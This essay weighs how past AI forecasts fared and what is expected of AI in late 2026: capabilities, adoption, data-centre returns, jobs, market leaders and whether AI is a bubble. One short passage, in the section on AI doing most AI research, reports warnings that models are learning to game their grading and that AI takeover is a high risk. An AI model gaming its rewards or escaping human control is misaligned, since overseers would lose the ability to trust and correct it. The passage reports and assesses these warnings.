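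Investors could not be as vague as forecasters. A forecaster in 2007 could predict only that people would buy smartphones. Someone who bought Nokia's shares that year was also betting on one company, over the next few years and at that day's price, and had much less evidence for any of those bets than for the spread of smartphones.

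## AI forecasts that have already come due

Over the past decade, people who forecast AI were sometimes far too cautious and sometimes far too optimistic. AI reached the top level in mathematics years or even decades before most of them expected, but it did not replace radiologists, and driverless taxis came into wide use five to ten years later than forecast. Early forecasts of which companies would lead were roughly right about OpenAI and Nvidia and mostly wrong about Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories.

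### Mathematics came early

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier contests, and others were experts in AI or another relevant field. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the AI experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems. A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). NDTV counted seven perfect scores among the 666 human contestants.

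The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to this result and to the scores AI achieved on three tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages).

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
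| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the probability of getting all four would have been about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But better language models raised all the scores at once, so the results were closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

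The superforecasters' caution worked better on climate technology than on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Across the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, which helps explain why cautious people do well in such contests but did so badly on AI.

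In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI scores on several tests, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model then solved about 7% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress by 2025. A Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to what they had forecast for three years later.

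Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were near the middle of what he expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such exercises, rates Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus as the best calibrated. The Hypermind forecasters again underestimated the results the most. One bad miss was apparently enough for some people to correct their forecasts, at least when forecasting a year ahead.

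### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers were wrong about mathematics by much more. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 of them in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 in late 2023. The table shows when researchers thought AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do each task. The row for the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for North American university students, comes from 18 answers tabulated in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

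| Task | Survey | 50% chance by | Roughly when reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate like an untrained bilingual person | 2016 | 2024 | 2023 |
| Write a school essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 2016 | 2051 | 2025 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 |

In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student had scored 90.

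The 2023 survey gave the Millennium Prize problems as examples of famous open problems. An American institute has offered $1 million for each of the seven since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to another, about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI described in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

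The survey required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". Alpöge guided Claude much of the way, so the Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify. The fluid-flow solution comes closer, although another mathematician disputes whether the method was OpenAI's own. But the survey's forecasts were only for when a task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year if it tried. A solution in 2026 therefore suggests that the task was feasible earlier.

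Experts did better on a looser question, but their forecast was still too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. It happened within about a year. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% over 15 years would mean about 6% in the first year (1 − 0.4^(1/15)). The experts presumably expected AI to improve over time, so their implied chance for the first year was probably even lower.

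Researchers also expected some advances too soon. In 2016 they expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but it was still on the list of future tasks in 2023. Their answers also depended heavily on how Grace and colleagues worded the question. Researchers asked to name a year for each probability expected machines to beat humans at every task in 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for each year expected it in 34. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, which is nearly the same thing, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116. An error of a few years in such a forecast therefore means little, but an error of 24 years on a 27-year forecast is too large to blame on the wording alone.

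### Radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The ten-year deadline passed in November 2026.

Hospitals instead hired more radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to *The New York Times*. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, and the magazine *Works in Progress* put radiologists' average income at $520,000, up 48% since 2015. A medical student who had followed Hinton's advice would have missed one of the best job markets in medicine. Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and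 that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

He had some evidence for the capability. By 2017 researchers had a system that matched radiologists at spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays. But an employer who uses such a system at work relies on it for a whole job, including the parts the test left out. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, talk to other doctors and perform some procedures. Early systems usually looked for a single condition, and many did worse on images from hospitals whose data they had not trained on. Someone must also take legal responsibility for a missed cancer.

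Even a very useful system may not reduce the number of jobs. One study found that radiologists spent about 36% of their working time interpreting images. If AI halves that part, their total time per scan falls by 18%. Hospitals will then need as many radiologists as before if doctors order 22% more scans, because 1/0.82 is about 1.22. Cheaper and faster scans give doctors a reason to order more, and ageing populations also increase demand.

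AI can save a lot of work on narrow tasks. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each breast-screening image. A large trial there, with results published in 2023, used AI to pick out the images that needed only one reader. This cut the reading workload by 44% without reducing the number of cancers found. Radiologists still made the final decision, so the trial supports Hinton's forecast about the technology's usefulness much more than his forecast about the profession's future.

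### Self-driving cars

Car and technology companies made very specific promises about self-driving cars between 2015 and 2020.

| Company | Date of promise | What it promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2015 | Full autonomy in about two years | Opened a small taxi service in 2025, with staff in the cars |
| Ford | 2016 | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels by 2021 | Its self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
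| Lyft | 2016 | Self-driving cars for most of its rides by 2021 | Human drivers provided almost all rides |
| General Motors | 2017 | A taxi service in big cities in 2019 | Charged for driverless rides from 2022, gave up in 2024 |
| Waymo | 2018 | Enough cars for a million trips a day by about 2022 | About 57,000 trips a day in early 2026 |
| Tesla | 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |

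Robotaxi services did eventually work. In early 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American urban areas. That was still about 6% of the daily volume it had planned for 2022. Baidu had reached 250,000 rides a week in China by late 2025. The direction was right, but the timing was several years off, and Ford and General Motors, which spent billions of dollars, had left the robotaxi business before it grew.

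A few people doubted the promises about self-driving cars for the right reason. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, recall that Allyn-Feuer predicted in 2016 that cars that drive themselves without a human ready to take over would not be on or near the market by 2021, because of the "long tail of unusual situations". The prediction was right about the car makers but slightly too pessimistic about Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020.

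Rare events make a demonstration a poor guide to a product. In its first official report to California on its self-driving cars, covering late 2014 to late 2015, Google counted one takeover by a test driver about every 1,200 miles. A passenger could have ridden for weeks without seeing a problem. But American drivers have a crash serious enough to report to the police only about once every 500,000 miles. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because most takeovers would not have ended in a crash. Still, a company could not remove the driver until it had dealt with events too rare to see in a demonstration.

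This also helps explain why mathematics went so differently. A computer can check a proof, a failed attempt harms nobody, and a proof is useful as soon as it is correct. A taxi company needs permits, depots, cleaners and insurance, and must repeat some of that work in each city. The need for similar complementary investments delayed factory electrification. Grace and colleagues told the researchers they surveyed to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a date from those surveys does not predict when an employer will stop hiring people.

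### How recent forecasts are doing

The most closely watched recent forecast is "AI 2027", a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over more and more of the company's research. The scenario includes many numbers so that readers can check its predictions. The table shows some of the results, mainly from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecast.

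| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue reaches $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| China's best models are about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | About 7 months |
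| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | Had not happened by August 2026 |

In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress was running at about 65% of the speed in its AI 2027 scenario. At that speed, an event the scenario places one year after its start would happen after about 18 months. In August, the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

That increase probably overstates how much progress sped up, because the method changed too. The August version left out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores that had come in low. The February figure was 58% to 66% when averaged by category but 75% when averaged across individual predictions, mainly because almost half of them were about computing power, which was nearly on schedule. The forecasters were also grading their own work, but an outside tracker, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions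 vs reality* (2026), reached a broadly similar result. It rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and 4 as behind, and the rest could not yet be settled.

The most important quantity in the scenario's later chapters is how much AI speeds up AI research, which is also the hardest to measure. An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that programmers took longer to finish their tasks with early-2025 AI tools than without them. A later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made their coding four times as fast. People are poor judges of their own speed, and coding is only part of research, so the speed-up for research as a whole could be much lower.

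AI Futures Project's expected dates moved later during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Other recent forecasts also missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a public survey in which participants expected a score of 88% on the software test by the end of 2025. The result was 81%. Their forecast of the leading AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they were about right on test scores overall and expected the public to worry about AI more than it did. Although revenue beat the survey forecast, it fell short of an earlier, bolder one. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational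 Awareness" sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by around 2026, but *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) cites $60 billion as the most generous estimate that spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel again underestimated the speed of AI progress in 2026. METR measures the longest software tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, a reasonable assumption, but most of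 the increase expected for the year came from a single release. M'Hamdi and Jeong found the same kind of jumps in electronic components.

In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster grades ten predictions about what AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of the year. The forecaster already considers one of them wrong, that AI without special training would be unable to play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. Anthropic's Fable model finished one of the games in June, in about 50 hours of play.

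The State of AI Report has the longest record of yearly AI predictions. It graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is 48% correct, or 57% if a partly correct prediction counts as half. The report looked only a year ahead, but it chose its predictions to be interesting, so these results don't show that AI is especially hard to predict.

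### Which companies people expected to lead

Expectations about companies are harder to recover, because few people wrote them down as forecasts. Valuations, leaked documents and share prices give a rough idea of the common view in early 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch, and in late January 2025, just after DeepSeek released its R1 model.

| | Early 2023 | After DeepSeek's release | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
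| OpenAI | Clear leader | Cheap rivals would undercut it | One of three leaders |
| Google | Slow, with its search business at risk | Catching up | One of three leaders |
| Anthropic | Small challenger | Cheap rivals would undercut it | One of three leaders |
| Meta | Distracted, then the favourite in open-weight models | Would gain from cheaper AI | Well behind the leaders |
| Nvidia | Main supplier of chips | Would sell fewer chips | Sales about three times as high |
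| Chinese laboratories | Years behind | Nearly level | Months behind, but first in open-weight models |

In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest about $10 billion in OpenAI, in a deal that reportedly valued it at $29 billion. A few months later investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion. By the autumn of 2025 OpenAI's valuation had risen about 17-fold and that of Anthropic, the less popular bet, about 45-fold, before allowing for the new shares each had issued. OpenAI also underestimated its own growth, telling investors in late 2022 to expect $1 billion of revenue in 2024, when it took in about $3.7 billion.

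Google's revenue from search grew from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024, despite predictions that AI would soon ruin its business. Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, wrote in December 2022 that the company "may be only a year or two away from total disruption". Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in one day in February 2023, after its chatbot made a factual mistake in an advertisement. Google's Gemini models later caught up, and the company already had the researchers, its own chips and billions of users. People who expected its collapse had noticed a slow product launch and gave too little weight to these advantages, which Nokia and BlackBerry mostly lacked in 2007.

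In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over free, open-weight models. The engineer named Meta as the one clear winner, because outside programmers were improving its Llama model at no cost to the company. Open-weight models became very good, but Chinese companies now make the best ones. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its index of model ability and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, though it had not tested Meta's strongest version.

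In a 2023 presentation to investors, which TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic argued that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". "AI 2027" also predicted that one company would pull away. But in early 2026 the leading American companies were within about two months of one another. The gap may still widen if AI starts to speed up its own development, but so far rivals have copied each advance quickly.

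DeepSeek said that the computing to train the model behind R1 cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out about $590 billion in market value, because investors thought cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Investors were right that training would get more efficient, but companies used the savings to build better models and serve many more people. Nvidia's shares set a new record that June. Its revenue rose from $39 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 to $115.8 billion in the one reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

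In 2023, analysts correctly identified Nvidia as the winner but underestimated the size of its market, even three months ahead. In May they expected about $7 billion of revenue for the next quarter, and the company reported $13.5 billion.

The same week in January 2025 persuaded many commentators that Chinese laboratories had caught up with American ones. That was closer to the truth than the common view in 2023 that American limits on chip exports seemed likely to keep China years behind. But AI Futures Project still estimated the gap at about seven months in August 2026. Many customers have cared more about price and openness than about that gap. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor all use Chinese models, according to a congressional report that The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

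## What is widely expected of AI in late 2026, claim by claim

In late 2026, most investors, technology companies and AI researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and to spread through the economy. They disagree much more about whether the companies building data centres will get their money back, when AI will change productivity and employment, and who will profit. These expectations include at least six claims, which depend on different parts of a forecast, such as its direction, timing or choice of winners.

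| Claim | Part of the forecast it mostly depends on |
|---|---|
| Capabilities keep rising quickly | Direction, and the timing of each advance |
| Use spreads through the economy | Direction and size |
| Data-centre spending pays off | Size and timing, and for any one company, winners |
| Large effects on productivity and jobs arrive by stated dates | Timing and use |
| Today's leading firms stay ahead | Winners |
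| AI soon does most AI research, with serious danger | Timing |

### Capabilities keep rising quickly

Almost everyone who builds AI believes this. The forecasts that could be checked in 2026 support it, because AI solved famous mathematical problems decades before researchers expected.

The technology writer Ed Zitron, a prominent dissenter, argues in the Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* that language models work by probability, so users can't rely on them to do the same thing twice. This matters less when a computer can check the results, because a mathematician can run a model a hundred times and keep the one proof that passes. But if a company gives a model a job with 100 steps, and each step has a 99% chance of success, the model will finish correctly only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would finish correctly 90% of the time, so a small gain in reliability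 can make a model useful for long jobs quite suddenly.

It is less clear how long AI can keep improving at its current pace. Some of the progress comes from extra computing power, and spending on that can't keep growing as it has. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent 84% more on data centres and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. At that growth rate, their annual capital spending would rise from about $730 billion in 2026 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of American output.

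Goldman Sachs expects much slower growth. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites the bank's baseline forecast, in which AI-related capital expenditure rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 16% a year. For the recent trend to continue, better algorithms and cheaper chips would then have to supply more of the improvement. They may well do so, but anyone who extends the trend is assuming that they will.

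### Use spreads through the economy

Hardly anybody disputes this claim, but estimates of how far AI has already spread vary a lot. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one part of the business. These figures are compatible because most American businesses are small, while McKinsey mostly surveys larger companies and counts any that use AI in a single department.

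The Census figure is consistent with quite different futures. On an S-shaped curve, growth is fastest when half of the eventual users have joined. If only half of businesses will ever use AI, a share of 25% means growth is about to slow, but if nearly all of them will, the fastest growth is still to come.

Some people expect AI's use to stay shallow. DeLong, in *Bubbles, Productive &amp; Unproductive; Builders; &amp; Bots*, quotes the economist and venture capitalist Bill Janeway, who says that businesses tolerate very few errors when the stakes are high, and that people have to check what AI produces. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. AI drafts it almost instantly, but checking the draft takes 20 minutes, and one draft in four has to be thrown out and the report written by hand. The average report then takes 35 minutes, so AI saves 25 minutes rather than the full hour a demonstration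 might suggest. DeLong is more optimistic, because people who can question a database in ordinary language no longer need an analyst to do it for them, a change he compares to the spread of literacy.

### Data-centre spending pays off

The four largest spenders raised their plans during 2026, by Fitzgerald's figures:

| Company | Planned for 2026, as of January ($ billion) | As of October ($ billion) |
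|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | Over 640 | 720–740 |

The total is a little over 2% of American output, although some of the money goes abroad. Britain spent 7.3% of its output on railways in 1847. Goswami reports that analysts expected this spending to grow by about 20% in both 2024 and 2025, but it grew by more than 50% each year.

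Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and could take in $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. Zitron and the economist Dean Baker are among those who doubt that AI spending will pay off. Zitron says AI costs five to ten times what it earns.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, and a profit of $65.3 billion. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, shows that $60.1 billion of the revenue came from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres. More than half of Nvidia's revenue is therefore hyperscalers' capital expenditure. People often cite Nvidia's sales as evidence that this spending is justified, but the sales don't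 show that the hyperscalers' own customers will pay enough to cover the cost.

By a rough calculation, those customers would have to pay the four companies about $139 billion a year, on top of electricity and staff costs, for the companies to recover their 2026 spending of $730 billion and earn 10% a year on it. Google says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest to data centres, which last between seven and 40. The calculation assumes that all four companies divide their spending this way and that the buildings last 20 years. The equipment would then have to bring in about $109 billion a year and the buildings $30 billion. If the equipment became worthless after three years, the total would rise to $221 billion a year.

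Revenue was far below that level in 2025. By Goswami's figures, the same four companies invested about $560 billion in AI infrastructure in 2024 and 2025 and earned roughly $35 billion from AI-specific products. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because AI also improves advertising and attracts customers to ordinary cloud services, and no company reports that income separately. Amazon's total also includes spending outside its cloud business. The cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent last quarter.

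The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital expenditure, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Google has also promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years.

Companies may have good reason to spend even if they expect poor returns overall. Goswami compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies will each earn $10 billion a year if neither builds a data centre, and $6 billion if both do. If only one builds, it earns $14 billion and its rival earns $2 billion. Each company earns more by building, whatever the other does, so both build, and each earns $4 billion a year less than if neither had built. That every large company is investing is therefore weak evidence that the investments will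 pay off.

OpenAI is the most obvious example of dependence on fast growth. It ended 2025 with revenue of about $20 billion a year and commitments to spend more than $1.4 trillion over eight years. Goswami calculates that its revenue must grow about 59% a year to reach the $200 billion it needs to make a profit in 2030. At 40% a year, it would reach $108 billion. Forrester's 1999 forecast for online shopping assumed growth of almost 59% a year, but sales grew less than half as fast as forecast.

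### Large effects on productivity and jobs arrive by stated dates

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made one of the few predictions about jobs that include both a number and a date. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, although the economy lost jobs that month, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The November figure is evidence only against the earliest dates in Amodei's forecast, because his period runs until May 2030 and losses among young office workers may not show up in the national rate.

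Economists' estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ widely. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years, or 16% in total. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT put the gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years. The two estimates use slightly different measures of productivity, but that explains little of the gap.

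Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average saving on those tasks:

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

He took the savings from early studies of tools that are now obsolete, and both numbers could easily be too low. Tripling both would raise the gain to 6%. Most of the disagreement is about timing, meaning how many tasks companies will find worth handing over to AI by a given date.

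Current evidence fits neither extreme well. Goswami reports that a coding assistant made JPMorgan's engineers 10% to 20% more productive. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily all gained as much, output per worker would rise by 1.6% to 3.2%, already more than Acemoglu's limit. But programmers probably gain more than most people. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as a year before.

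A sceptic can read that 37% as a sign that AI doesn't pay, and an optimist can reply that factories gained little from electric motors until they changed their layout. The survey doesn't settle the argument, because profits would be small at this stage in either case. But it makes a large effect on the whole economy by 2027 or 2028 harder to believe.

### Today's leading firms stay ahead

Investors are paying prices that make sense only if some of today's AI leaders keep their position. In November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest public offering ever. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion. Someone who bought that day would earn 10% a year without dividends only if the company were worth about $4.5 trillion in 2036. Apple, the most valuable company on the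 American market, is now worth $5.1 trillion.

DeLong doubts that companies like Anthropic will earn such profits. He expects model makers to sell a commodity, with most of the benefit going to users, partly because the big technology companies will spend almost anything to avoid having a worse model than their rivals. In *There isn't just one AI bubble, strategist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the strategist Dhaval Joshi describes three possible outcomes. A few companies with strong defences could keep the profits, as Google did in search. Individual professionals could keep them, such as a top lawyer who uses AI to replace staff and still charges the same fees. Or competition could be so intense that prices collapse and consumers get nearly all the benefit.

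The growth of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is evidence for the third outcome. Many American companies already use cheap Chinese ones. The two Republican committee chairs behind the congressional report on this practice want to bar such models from federal contract work, so the winners may depend partly on law. American suppliers are releasing open-weight models too. Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). A company that rents out computing power can profit from a free model, much as Google profited from giving away Android.

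In the product categories Golder and Tellis studied, a single clear leader kept its position only about half the time. AI has at least three leaders, so each one's chance of keeping its position is presumably lower.

### AI soon does most AI research, with serious danger

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that people do not know how to keep a superintelligent AI under control.

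AI is already good at some of the judgement that research requires. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose experiments for a separate coding agent to run and drew conclusions from the results. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

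Eight tasks are a small sample, and they do not cover everything that researchers do. The work that AI does not speed up can limit how much research speeds up overall. If AI does 80% of research work ten times as fast and the other 20% takes as long as before, research goes 1 / (0.20 + 0.80/10), or about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the 80% instantly, research would go only five times as fast. "AI does most AI research" could therefore come true without the explosive progress that people often expect from it.

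DeLong compares older religious expectations of the end of the world with the belief that machines will soon bring salvation or doom. The comparison may help explain why some people hold that belief, but it isn't evidence about what AI will do.

The warning will also be hard to score. If "high risk" means 30% and a sceptic puts the risk at 1%, Christiano gives a 70% chance of no takeover by November 2029 and the sceptic gives 99%. That outcome would favour the sceptic by only about 1.4 to 1. Past technologies are little help either, since people did not fear that railways or mobile phones would take control.

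### Whether AI is a bubble

Anthropic's share sale supports the top score that Goldfarb gave AI on his and Kirsch's bubble framework, at least on two factors, pure plays and novice investors. Anthropic was the first major AI laboratory whose shares the public could buy, and it set aside up to 20% of the offer for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). That is about $16 billion at the offer price. Not all individual investors are novices, though, and the framework does not predict when prices will fall.

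Some prices have already fallen a long way. Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, compares how much technology shares had lost from their peak by the end of 2000 and by late November 2026:

| Company | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | −60% | −64% |
| Oracle | −37% | −60% |
| Cisco | −52% | −30% |
| Micron | −63% | −53% |
| Qualcomm | −54% | −42% |
| Seagate | −37% | −60% |
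| Nvidia | −62% | −48% |

The list covers only companies that survived the first crash, so it leaves out newer ones. A recession followed in 2001 and brought a second fall in share prices, which has not happened this time. Baker (2026) argues in *The AI Bubble* that the bubble is deflating and still has far to go. AI shares recovered somewhat at the start of December, but the Nasdaq lost 2.4% on 4 December after a report that Nvidia was delaying a quarterly filing. The American stock-market regulator is examining Nvidia's accounting (Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*). The examination does not establish wrongdoing, but false accounts did help prolong the booms in railways and telecommunications.

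People who think real revenue supports the boom reply that the leading companies, unlike most dot-coms, earn large profits. Wang and Chen argue that investors should judge each part of the industry separately. They find solid support for the biggest suppliers of chips and computing, and signs of a bubble among private model makers, thinly profitable app companies and speculative data-centre projects. They also cite research showing that a steep rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily lower the average return.

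Nvidia's price looks modest relative to its profit. At the $3.6 trillion that ABC News reported, the company was worth about 14 times its annualized profit for the latest quarter, while Cisco in 2000 was worth about 200 times its profit. However, Nvidia's profit may be temporary. The investment firm GMO (2026) points out that investors paid record multiples of record earnings in 1929 and 2000. Joshi calls the current boom a "profit margin bubble" because he expects competition to lower chip prices.

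Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to make its chips. If it sold the same number of chips at half the price, its quarterly revenue would fall to $58 billion, but it would still pay about $29 billion to make them and $9 billion for research and other expenses. Its operating profit would fall from $77.5 billion to about $20 billion, or by 74%, even if people used AI as much as before.

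Some of Nvidia's sales also depend on its own money. In 2025 it agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy millions of its chips. Goswami cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that such circular deals could account for up to 15% of Nvidia's revenue by 2027. Removing 15% of the latest quarter's revenue would still leave $98 billion, 73% more than Nvidia's total a year earlier. Circular deals therefore can't explain most of the growth, but they link companies, so one company's failure would hurt its suppliers and investors at once.

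Many people also worry about an AI bubble. In November 2025, more than half of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey thought AI shares were in one. Nvidia's shares kept climbing until October 2026, so anyone who had borrowed to bet against them would have had to keep the bet open for almost a year.

### How far history is a guide

Odlyzko is sceptical of comparisons between railways and AI. He told Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for. This difference is a good reason to expect more mistakes about how people will use AI. But railway investors still misjudged how far people would travel and how many lines would compete for them, even though they understood the product. AI companies also already have many paying customers, unlike the bidders for 3G licences.

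Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than track or cable, so late demand costs their owners more. Consider an asset that would earn the same amount every year, but whose customers arrive three years late. At a 10% discount rate, a railway line that lasts 40 years loses 25% of its value, while a server that lasts six years loses 57%. By Goswami's account, demand for computing still exceeded supply in mid-2026, so the risk is mainly to the capacity companies are now adding. But companies need to forecast only about six years of demand for servers, which is easier than forecasting 40, and a glut would shrink quickly if they stopped buying.

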